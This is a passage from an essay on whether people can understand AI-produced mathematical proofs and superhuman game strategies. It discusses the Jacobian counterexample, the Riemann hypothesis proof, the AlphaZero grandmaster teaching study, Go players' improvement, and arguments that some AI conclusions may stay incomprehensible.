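The extended theory must also account for why the equal column totals explain the sum and not the reverse. Gijsbers answers that we can see immediately how to construct a sequence with equal column totals, and the sum then follows. He admits that what is immediately clear may vary from person to person. This is a weakness if we want an objective theory of mathematical explanation, but it matters less for judging whether a particular person understands a theorem.

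### Checking a proof and understanding it

Someone can check that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 by adding them one at a time. In *The Wandering Must Continue* (Park, 2026), a mathematician argues that understanding begins only when one pairs the numbers into a hundred columns of 101. Someone who adds them one at a time is better off than Grimm's calculator user because she has done the work herself, but she still may not see why the total is 5,050.

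Longer proofs can have the same problem. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who observed that most people are not satisfied with confirming every step. They also want to know why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another". Gupta and Pruthi apply three abilities from the philosopher and mathematician Jeremy Avigad's account of understanding a proof. A person should be able to tell the key steps from the routine ones, explain why the key steps were natural to try, and outline the whole argument.

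Their example is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares, as 13 is 3² + 2². Zagier considers all the ways of writing the prime as x² + 4yz, where x, y and z are positive whole numbers. For 13, the possible values of (x, y, z) are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). He gives a rule that pairs off these triples and always leaves exactly one over, so the number of triples is odd. Swapping y and z pairs them differently, but because their number is odd, at least one must again be left over. In that triple y equals z, so the prime is x² + (2y)². For 13, the triple is (3, 1, 1), which gives 9 + 4.

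The proof depends on the fact that a prime p can be factored only as 1 × p. The number 21, which is not prime, has four triples: (1, 1, 5), (1, 5, 1), (3, 1, 3) and (3, 3, 1). Zagier's rule leaves two of them over, one for each way of factoring 21, as 1 × 21 and as 3 × 7. The number of triples is therefore even, so swapping y and z need not leave any over, and 21 is in fact not the sum of two squares.

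A reader who has followed this far can pick out the key step, outline the argument and answer a what-if question about it. But they probably don't know how anyone could have thought of Zagier's rule, so they still lack one of the abilities Avigad describes. This seems to be a gap in their understanding of the proof more than of the theorem. Similarly, a family can understand why their house burned down without knowing what made the investigator look at the wiring.

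A formal proof gives us a crude way to ask what-if questions. We can delete a hypothesis of the theorem and run the computer check again. If the proof still passes, the theorem didn't need that hypothesis. If it fails, the checker reports where, but the theorem might still be true without the hypothesis, by a different proof. The person running the checks would also have to make sense of the reports.

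Mathematicians need more from a machine than right answers. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) describe Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that can tell whether any mathematical statement is true. Mathematicians could ask it about as many altered theorems as they liked. Rav thought this would be a disaster for mathematics, because people develop new concepts and methods while they search for proofs. Those who relied on the oracle would also be like Eleanor with her friend on the phone, able to answer every question correctly without understanding the answers.

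### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026, a mathematician working with AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an old conjecture about polynomial maps, with a counterexample that anyone can check by hand. These maps take several numbers as inputs and calculate the same number of outputs using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures roughly how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each input. If the determinant is never zero, inputs that are close together always give different outputs. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, no two inputs, however far apart, give the same output, and another polynomial map can undo the first.

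A spiral ramp shows why this was not obvious. Each step up the ramp takes a person above a different spot on the ground, but after a full turn they are directly above where they started. The conjecture implied that nothing similar ever happens with polynomial maps of this kind.

The counterexample takes inputs x, y and z to the outputs

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

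2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes some algebra to confirm. It also sends three different inputs, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second of these inputs, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, so the outputs are

−13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

−3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed all this with the proof-checking program Isabelle. They report that Levent Alpöge announced the example on July 20. According to his announcement, Akhil Mathew had prompted the question, and the AI system Claude Fable had done work that led to the example. They also checked that adding inputs that the map leaves unchanged gives counterexamples in every higher dimension. The conjecture is still open for two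 inputs.

So people could be certain within minutes that the conjecture was false, without having to trust a formal proof, but they had no idea why the example worked. For the determinant to be constant, more than a thousand coefficients have to vanish at once, many more than the number of adjustable coefficients in the formulas.

Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explain one aspect of it. If we multiply x by some number and divide y by that number and z by its square, the outputs change in a matching way. Using −1 as the number turns (1, −3/2, 13/2) into (−1, 3/2, 13/2), so it is no accident that these two inputs are mirror images. With two further conditions, they work out exactly which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formulas. They leave open why these combinations have the coefficients they do, and their conditions don't show why the determinant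 is constant, which is the main thing that needs explaining.

### Tao's explanation

The mathematician Terence Tao published a much fuller explanation, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new the day after the announcement. Others had already explained the example in geometric terms. Tao wanted an account that used little advanced geometry and left as few apparent miracles as possible.

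The account starts with multiplication. Take a linear polynomial L = as + bt and a quadratic polynomial Q = cs² + dst + et². Their product is the cubic polynomial

ac·s³ + (ad + bc)·s²t + (ae + bd)·st² + be·t³

We can think of this as a map from the five coefficients of L and Q to the four coefficients of their product. A counterexample needs three properties: inputs close together must give different outputs, some inputs further apart must give the same output, and the inputs must fill ordinary three-dimensional space, or something that a polynomial change of variables can turn into it. Tao obtains these properties one at a time.

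Different choices of L and Q can give the same product. A typical cubic is the product of three different linear factors, and any of the three can be L, with the product of the other two as Q. The cubic alone therefore does not determine which factor was L.

We also have to make sure that inputs close together give different outputs. As things stand they may not, because we can double L and halve Q without changing the product. Tao prevents this by requiring that

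a²e − abd + b²c = 1

The expression on the left, called the resultant, is zero exactly when L and Q share a root. Setting it to 1 fixes the scale and keeps the root of L away from the roots of Q. If L and Q then change slightly, their roots move only slightly, and we can still tell from the product which root belongs to L.

There are now effectively four inputs and four outputs, but the inputs don't fill ordinary four-dimensional space. Tao therefore keeps only a slice, the cubics whose coefficients satisfy one further linear equation. Each possible slice corresponds to its own cubic expression. Apart from changes of variables, there are three cases, in which this expression has three different roots, a double root or a triple root, and only the double-root case works.

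In that case we can take the slice in which s²t has the coefficient 1, so that ad + bc = 1. For a fixed nonzero a, we can choose any b and c, and the two equations then determine d and e. If a is zero, the equations become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, so b and c must both be 1, while d and e can be anything. The solutions for each value of a therefore form a plane, and Tao shows that these planes fit together into ordinary three-dimensional space.

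With a triple root, the slice requires, for example, the coefficient of s³ to be 1, so ac = 1. This is impossible when a is zero, so one of the planes is missing and the inputs no longer fill the space.

This account makes the original formulas much less mysterious. The input x is simply a, and the expression 1 + xy that keeps appearing is b. The three outputs are the remaining coefficients of the cubic, two of them doubled. The output (−1/4, 0, 0) therefore stands for the cubic

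s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2)

and the three inputs in the quick check are the three ways of choosing one of these factors as L.

It also lets us answer questions that would take some work with the formulas alone, such as how many inputs lead to a given output. The output (0, 0, 0) stands for s²t, whose factors are s, s and t. L can't be s, because it would then share a root with Q, so L must be t, and there is only one input. The output (1/27, 2/3, 2) stands for (s + t/3)³, so L and Q would share a root whichever factor we chose, and no input leads there. By the test of unfamiliar cases close to the original, someone who can work this out understands the counterexample much better than someone who has only checked it.

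Tao could verify by calculation that the double-root slice works, but wrote that he did not have "a completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. The calculation shows that the result depends on the slice. He seems to want a reason that would have let him expect this without doing the calculation. That would be a deeper explanation, but he could lack it and still have some understanding of why the example works.

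Tao disclosed that he had used an AI chatbot to discuss aspects of the problem and to confirm several calculations. The disclosure does not specify which ideas, if any, came from the chatbot, so the case is weak evidence about whether AI can supply such explanations. But the case does show that people can very quickly come to understand a result found with AI, at least when the result is short and experts already know the relevant mathematics.

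### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was far longer. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, introduces as a sum:

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler found that the same function is a product with one factor for each prime, so its behavior contains information about how the primes are distributed. Mathematicians can extend it to values of s for which the sum itself has no total. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the hypothesis places every point where the extended function is zero on a single line. (Claude Fable 5.2 wrote this introduction at Dunn's request, so AI can already help people understand what the hypothesis means.)

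As a result, we know how much the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high. The hypothesis implies that the error at this point is at most about 550. If there had been a zero away from the line, the errors would eventually have become much larger than the hypothesis allows. Mathematicians drew conclusions like this for decades without knowing whether the hypothesis or its negation was impossible, so reasoning about impossible suppositions need not be as strange as the example of 17 makes it seem.

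Alpöge announced the proof on November 20, 2026. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates suggests that people will remember this as the moment when they realized that AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof arrived as roughly 17 million lines of code with no paper to explain it. A 76,000-line version appeared five days after the announcement. Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions and describes his computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

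The new version is less than half a percent as long as the first, which should make it much easier to study, but a short proof can leave out what a reader needs to know. Zagier's proof is a single sentence, and many mathematicians who can check it struggle to understand it. Kevin Buzzard's remark that nobody yet knew why the theorem was true was about what people understood in November, and neither the length of the code nor its correctness could have refuted it.

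Number theorists do know that the argument descends from a method Sergei Stepanov developed for a simpler counterpart of the problem, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov constructs a polynomial that is zero at every solution. If the polynomial has degree 100, it has at most 100 zeros, so there are at most 100 solutions. If it also has a tenfold zero at each solution, as (x − 3)¹⁰ has at 3, then each solution accounts for ten of the hundred zeros, and there are at most 10 solutions. For a given degree, zeros that repeat more times give a stronger result.

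Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to these repeated zeros. The new proof instead uses a long chain of constructions from another part of number theory. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

From this outline, a reader can tell what would happen without a substitute for repeated zeros, which is that the bound would be too weak. The outline does not show why the substitute works, or which parts of the proof are essential and which could be simpler. A person who learned only the outline would understand the proof about as well as the boy would understand the fire if someone told him that electricity makes heat.

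Experts have begun to teach one another more. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear Thorne talk about the proof.

### When people simplify an AI's ideas

Another result from November 2026 was published in a form that was easier to follow. Suppose we know the cost of each possible road between a set of towns, and we want to connect all the towns as cheaply as possible. The cheapest network is called a minimum spanning tree. Computer scientists had long looked for a method that always finds it in time proportional to the number of possible roads, without making random choices. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one on November 23.

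Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that the three credited the main ideas entirely to an AI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. They verified, simplified and clarified the argument. Simplifying a proof without breaking it requires knowing which parts it needs, which is a kind of what-if knowledge. So they presumably understand the result quite well, even though they did not come up with it. This is also better evidence than the Jacobian case that AI can produce ideas people can understand, because here the AI supplied the ideas and not only an example.

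*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) describes a similar case from the study of fluids. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI to extend other mathematicians' work on whether the speed of a fluid can become infinite. Buckmaster then explained the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call. In September, OpenAI released an AI proof on the same problem, with 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean. At first, nobody publicly claimed to have read all of it. A human collaborator who has followed the work can explain what matters in it, which is not clear from a mass of correct steps alone.

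### The mathematicians' dispute

Mathematicians disagree about how much such proofs achieve. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that a proof without insight leaves the most important work undone. His main example is the search for formulas that solve equations using only arithmetic and roots. In the 1820s, Niels Abel proved that no such formula exists for the general fifth-degree equation. Évariste Galois later showed how the symmetries of an equation's solutions determine whether it can be solved this way. His theory explains why x⁵ = 2 has such a solution, the fifth root of 2, while x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 has none. Abel's proof settled the general question, but Galois's theory also applies to each particular equation and became fundamental to algebra.

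Klainerman makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's result on fluids. The AI constructed a flow that breaks down, but he considers this flow highly unphysical and expects it to be very unstable. He would rather know whether fluids behave well under all but a few exceptional starting conditions. In Woodward's terms, he wants to know how the outcome depends on the starting conditions, and the AI found only one case in which the flow breaks down.

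Weatherall and Wolfson go further and argue that simply generating correct proofs does not contribute to mathematics at all. They point out that some failed proofs have been extremely valuable. Their claim seems too strong for AI proofs. Knowing that the Jacobian conjecture is false saves people from trying to prove it, and it gave Tao something to explain. Part of the disagreement is about what to count as mathematics, as it was with De Toffoli and Duede's objection to the word "proof".

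According to Klainerman, Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medalist, takes the opposite view and predicts that within a few years AI will be superhuman at mathematics and will propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. If so, AI could create new theories, as Galois did, as well as prove theorems, as Abel did. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible, partly because it demoralizes young mathematicians. He argues that AI does well when people have already formulated the questions and developed the concepts, but he doubts that it can create new theories.

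The effect on young mathematicians doesn't affect whether Tsimerman is right. The minimum spanning tree result supports his view, since AI supplied its main ideas, and so does Claude's contribution to the Riemann proof. But both answered questions that people had asked, and the Riemann proof built on Stepanov's method, so Klainerman can reply that neither created a new theory.

Two tests that Gamburd describes would provide better evidence. Timothy Gowers wants to see AI prove theorems by surprising methods that "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". Peter Sarnak would give an AI no access to existing mathematics and ask it to settle a deep conjecture. He expects it to fail, but adds that if it succeeded, people might know that important statements are true without understanding why. Success on Gowers's test would be better news for human understanding, because people have to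 understand a method before it can seem natural to them. An AI that starts from human theories is also more likely to produce something people can follow than one that has invented all its own concepts.

Even if Tsimerman is right, people would still have to learn what the AI had discovered. Srivastava (2026) argues in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* that understanding "is not transferable by file" and that each mind has to rebuild it. If a machine had produced an opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990, Srivastava writes, mathematicians would still have had to discover the ideas that made the later human proof important. The claim that each mind has to rebuild understanding resembles Hills's view of testimony, and it holds whether the explanation comes from Galois or from an AI. But it doesn't mean that people must find every explanation themselves. Students today learn Galois's theory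 from books, and could presumably learn an equally good theory from an AI.

Some mathematicians therefore want their profession to put more effort into explaining results. McBurnett quotes a lecture in which Tao called for less emphasis on being the first to solve a problem and more on "proof digestion", which includes exposition and refereeing. Tao considers it especially valuable when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Park proposes paying people to reconstruct and simplify major machine proofs, and to produce explanations rather than publications. Klainerman would welcome such work himself. He already uses AI to explain papers and test examples, and says that if it could also complete his proofs, he would have more time to find the concepts that unify them.

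## What grandmasters learned from a superhuman chess program

Chess players have had superhuman programs for much longer than mathematicians have. Chess also makes it easy to study what people can learn from such programs, because researchers can give a player one unfamiliar position after another and compare each answer with the program's. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, used this method with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. They looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters without explaining them in words.

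### Finding a concept that has no name

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests promising moves in a position and estimates who is winning. The search uses these suggestions and estimates to explore how the game might continue, and AlphaZero then plays the first move of the best line it has found. As in a language model, the network's activations are long lists of numbers. Schut and colleagues searched two of these lists for new concepts, one of which contains 16,384 numbers.

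They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in this activity, meaning a set of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a position a score, which should be higher when the concept is present.

Nobody could say in advance which positions contained an unknown concept, so the researchers relied on AlphaZero's choices. They took a line of play that it had chosen and one that it had explored and rejected. If AlphaZero chose the line because it brings about some concept, the positions along that line should score higher for the concept than those along the other. The researchers therefore looked for weights v such that

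v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the chosen and rejected lines. Among the weights that meet this condition, the method picks those with the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero.

Suppose there were only three numbers. After one move, they are (3, 1, 4) on the chosen line and (1, 2, 4) on the rejected one. After two moves, they are (4, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 3). The first number is higher on the chosen line both times, so a positive weight on that number alone is enough to give the chosen line the higher score.

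With thousands of numbers, many sets of weights could separate two lines by chance. The researchers reduced this risk by comparing the chosen line with several rejected ones that branched off at different points. For plans meant to avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

This method only reads activations, so AlphaZero's choice may not have depended on the direction the method finds. That matters less here than in an audit, because the players needed ideas that work in chess rather than a correct account of the program.

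### Keeping what is teachable and new

To find advanced ideas, the researchers focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, so it would score about 61% against the weaker one.

They then tested whether another program could learn each concept. For each direction, they collected example positions in which AlphaZero's chosen line again scored higher than a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of the examples. They trained the student on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Students improved much more after training on a concept's examples than on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

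To test for novelty, they tried to rebuild each remaining direction from patterns of activity in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always gave the more accurate result, which eliminated 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first test. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first test and 17 or 18 would pass both.

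A concept that passes fits AlphaZero's play better than human play, but people may already have had the idea. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts often combine familiar ideas, such as giving up a piece for a long-term advantage, in unfamiliar circumstances.

### Testing four grandmasters

All four players had held world championship titles and ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players got the same set. In the first phase, they tried to find the best move in about four puzzles per concept. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated.

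The players had a fixed amount of time to learn the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. At each stage, the players also summarized their thinking in their own words.

| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

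(The paper prints 16 and 6 for the last two players, but the counts give 17 and 9.) The players' combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%).

The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. If each of the ten changes had been equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, eight or more would have been improvements about 5% of the time. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12 (a measure of how far chance might have shifted the average). That standard error looks too small, because with eight increases and two decreases, all in whole puzzles, it could hardly be below 0.3.

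The lack of a control group is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The researchers compared their student programs with others trained on random positions, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters. With so few puzzles, the second test may have been easier. The players may also have learned only that the natural move was usually wrong. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but reply that top players search for surprising moves anyway. They do in ordinary games, but a player who has just seen a dozen surprising answers has good reason to look even harder. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

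### Understanding, recognition or skill?

Suppose the players did learn something specific to the concepts. It could still be less than an understanding of why AlphaZero's moves were good.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster puts a bishop on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This is normally a bad trade, because players value a queen at nine points and the other two pieces at six together. Here White is better after the trade because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but White would be lost if the pawn were still on h7.

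This explains the detour through g5 as Woodward's theory requires, by showing what the outcome depends on. But Schut and colleagues wrote the explanation for their readers. The grandmasters saw only moves and had to work out the pawn's importance for themselves.

Their scores do not show whether they did. A player could have solved some of the new puzzles out of a habit of looking for odd bishop moves, or by noticing that a position resembled the earlier examples. On Strevens's view, recognizing varied instances of something is a way of grasping it, so a player who noticed the resemblance might deserve some credit. But every puzzle in the test was an example of a concept the player had studied. Without positions that resembled the examples but didn't involve the concept, we can't tell how well the players recognized the concepts.

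A better test would include pairs of positions that differ in one detail, such as whether the pawn is on h6 or h7, and have the player judge whether the queen sacrifice works in each. A player with a taste for surprising moves would probably sacrifice the queen both times. The researchers could then ask the player to name another change that would ruin the plan, or to say what White should do if Black leaves the bishop alone. Grandmasters can answer many such questions by calculating, so the researchers would also have to ask similar ones before the lesson.

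The players' written comments are some evidence of understanding. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero moves its queen to d2. The grandmaster wrote that this "stops Ne4 and protects f4" and would leave the queen better placed if White later advanced a certain pawn. Giving an explanation in one's own words, as the player did here, is one of the abilities on Hills's list. Like the mother who had seen a lamp cord throw sparks, the player could draw on much earlier knowledge to see why an answer was right.

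But the comment concerns a single position. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common, and the grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4. The players may therefore have understood why particular moves were good without grasping the concept that connects them, if there is one. That may be enough for someone who wants to know why a move is good, but it would not be enough to apply the lesson to other positions.

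### How Go players changed

The board game Go offers evidence on a much larger scale. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and similar programs became publicly available in 2017. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. They scored each move as

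100 − (win rate after the program's best move − win rate after the player's move)

with win rates in percentage points. If the program's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the score is 97.

The scores changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of such research, describes another study that found a gain of about two points in less than two years, and a considerably larger one for younger players. It also describes a natural experiment that has the comparison the chess study lacks. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

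Shin and colleagues checked in several ways whether players had raised their scores by memorizing the program's moves. The moves that differed from the program's choice, about 60% of the total, also improved. So did moves later in the game, even though 99% of games have reached a sequence never seen before by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line. Replying to such a departure resembles answering a what-if question close to the original case, which a player who had memorized only the main line could not do.

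*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) gives some reason to trust such scores, even though they might reward players for resembling the programs they study with. In games between humans, the average gap in quality between a player's moves and the program's was smaller for winners (3.43) than for losers (3.88).

Go players seem to have learned something general, and the army comparison makes it likely that they learned it from the programs. The researchers measured only the moves played, so we don't know whether the players can say why the new moves are better. The Go players also had far more time than the four grandmasters, and according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, serious players now routinely use the programs for teaching and for reviewing games. A player who doubts a recommendation can try another move and see how the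 program responds. Schut and colleagues suggest adding this to their own method, so that players could find out what was wrong with the moves they had preferred.

### Learning a strategy by watching

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled experiment on learning without words, with 1,155 participants. Each participant made ten moves through a network of nodes, where every link added or subtracted points. A participant who avoided losses could earn at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points, while one who accepted three early losses of 50 could reach links worth 400 each and earn up to 7 × 400 − 150 = 2,650.

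People rarely found this out for themselves. The researchers set up 15 groups of humans, each with five generations of eight players who could learn from the generation before. Only one of these 600 people discovered the better strategy, and four others then learned it. In another 15 groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs that had learned the strategy by trial and error. Later players, all human, picked someone from the previous generation, watched a replay of that player's moves and copied them, and then tried on their own. In all 15 groups, someone in the second generation learned the strategy, and in nine it survived to the last generation.

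The participants had to apply the strategy to new networks each time, so they could not just repeat a sequence of moves. In each later generation, about 30% to 50% also wrote that they were deliberately accepting losses, although nobody had told them to and the next generation never saw what they wrote. These people could name something their high scores depended on.

It is less clear how well the participants understood this lesson. The researchers had discarded the roughly 9% of networks in which always taking the largest immediate reward did better than always seeking losses, so participants, as in the chess study, faced few cases where they had to recognize that the lesson didn't apply. One could ask them whether to start taking losses with only three moves left. Someone who had learned only that losses are good would say yes, while someone who understood that the losses open the way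 to larger rewards would say no, because there would be no time left to collect them.

The strategy can also be stated in one sentence, unlike the chess concepts. In pilot experiments, strategies that needed long, precise sequences of moves were too complex for participants to learn and pass on.

### Putting a program's ideas into words

Schut and colleagues taught with examples partly because they had no words for the concepts they had found. They point out that any description will make a new concept resemble old ones, and that a truly new one may need its own term. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people need such words to understand AI systems in general. A word would let players discuss a concept and ask about it, but they would still have to learn when it applies, as the case of the "thrimes" shows.

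Language models can describe chess moves fluently in existing words. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tested whether the ideas in such descriptions apply to positions other than the ones they were drawn from. They took 100 positions from master games and had language models explain why Stockfish, the strongest chess program, rated one move above another. They gave the models four positions that could arise from the better move and four that could arise from the worse one, and asked for an idea that was true only of the first four. They then checked the idea against new positions of both kinds, and against near misses, in which the player makes the better move but later throws away the advantage.

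An idea's score was its accuracy on whichever kind of position it handled worst. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the good positions from the bad ones but was also true of a near miss, so it did little to explain why the move was good. When the researchers just asked the models for ideas, Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 6.2%. In a second method, the models first built a stock of ideas that were more common in winning positions than in losing ones, and the researchers selected those that best fitted the move. This raised Fable's score to 29.6% and Sol's to 20.5%.

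Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods and preferred the second in about 60% of 232 judgments, but this result is so uncertain that they may have had no real preference. Liking an explanation is also poor evidence that a player learned from it. The players did not choose moves in new positions afterward, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether verbal explanations would have helped the grandmasters.

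*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a way to test this. A model would discuss a superhuman chess concept with a player, give examples and make up quizzes to find gaps in the player's understanding. The player would then predict whether the concept is present in new positions. Including near misses like Press and Golubev's would make this test much harder than the one the grandmasters took. The test would also need control groups. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), which concerns simple chess tactics, describes a suitable design in which some learners see recommended moves with useful explanations, some with empty ones and some with none, and all then solve new puzzles.

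## The argument that some AI conclusions will stay beyond human understanding

Schut and colleagues discarded most of their candidate chess concepts because a weaker program could not learn them from examples. Many of these were probably not chess ideas at all, but some may have been good ideas that were too hard to teach. A pessimist could expect the same of AI conclusions in general and argue as follows:

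1. To understand why p, a person must be able to answer a fair range of what-if questions about p.
2. To do that, the person needs a model of what p depends on, and must be able to hold this model in mind and use it.
3. For some conclusions of superhuman reasoning, every accurate model is too large or too alien for any person to hold and use.
4. So no explanation could make a person understand why those conclusions are true.

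The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. The first two premises are roughly what we would expect from the work of Woodward, Grimm and Hills, and the third is a prediction about AI.

### Too large or too alien

*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) compares the future of science to chess, where people trust an engine's move because the engine wins. It warns that AI systems may produce theories that predict experiments very accurately but that scientists cannot argue about or extend. Scientists also would not know when such a theory stops working, so they could not answer many what-if questions.

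In *Truth Without Comprehension*, Yu and Jia (2025) make a similar prediction about mathematics. One of their examples involves Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with 3² + 4² = 5². The problem is whether we can color every number from 1 to n red or blue so that no triple is all one color. In 2016, a computer search using an ordinary program, not a learned model, showed that we can do this up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The record of the search takes up about 200 terabytes, and a computing cluster needs about two days to check it.

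People have written very long proofs too. The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills about ten thousand journal pages. But mathematicians can usually summarize such a proof by its main ideas, and Yu and Jia suspect that many machine proofs have none. They point to theorems in logic showing that some true statements have only very long proofs within a given formal system, and they think it plausible that AI systems are producing proofs of this kind.

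Another group of arguments comes from information theory. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) measures an AI model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reproduces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A very short program can print a million sevens, but almost certainly no very short program can print a given million random digits. The paper proves that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that was never wrong would reproduce the model and so be a shorter program than the shortest one. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) derives a similar minimum length for complete and faithful explanations of a system that predicts as well as possible.

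These results concern descriptions of everything a system does. Someone who wants to know why one theorem is true doesn't have to predict the system's output for every other theorem, just as the patient's doctors could explain her pneumonia without explaining the model that detected it.

*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) comes closer to what the pessimist needs. It holds that to understand a move in a game, a person must break it down into steps that are each simple enough for a human mind. If a strategy is "algorithmically irreducible", no such chain of steps exists. The paper's example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake. The example is awkward because people later saw why the move mattered, and professionals have since learned a good deal from such programs. Formal proofs are also a problem for the argument,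 because they always break down into small steps. A patient person could check any one of these steps, and the difficulty is that there may be millions of them.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, consider whether a model could be too alien to understand, rather than too large. By this they mean that it could use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Ideas that people were unlikely to think of but could understand once they heard them don't count. Researchers might find where a language model represents such a distinction, switch it on and off, and measure the effect on the model's output, and still be unable to say what the distinction is.

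In support, Pierucci and colleagues argue that there are more possible distinctions among a model's internal states than there are finite descriptions. They accept that this leaves open whether any trained model uses a distinction that people can't describe. Any model that runs on a computer is a finite list of numbers, so whatever it computes has some finite description. A conclusion that seems too alien for people to understand may therefore just have a description that is too long to be useful.

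### How little understanding still counts

People understand most things only partly, so perhaps the first premise requires too much. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, sets out a logic in which understanding has levels. At the lowest level, a person has an explanation of p. At the next, which Wei takes to be ordinary understanding, they also have an explanation of why the first one explains p. Scientists reach higher levels, and ideal understanding requires all of them. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth in its orbit may understand the orbit well enough for a classroom but not for a university seminar.

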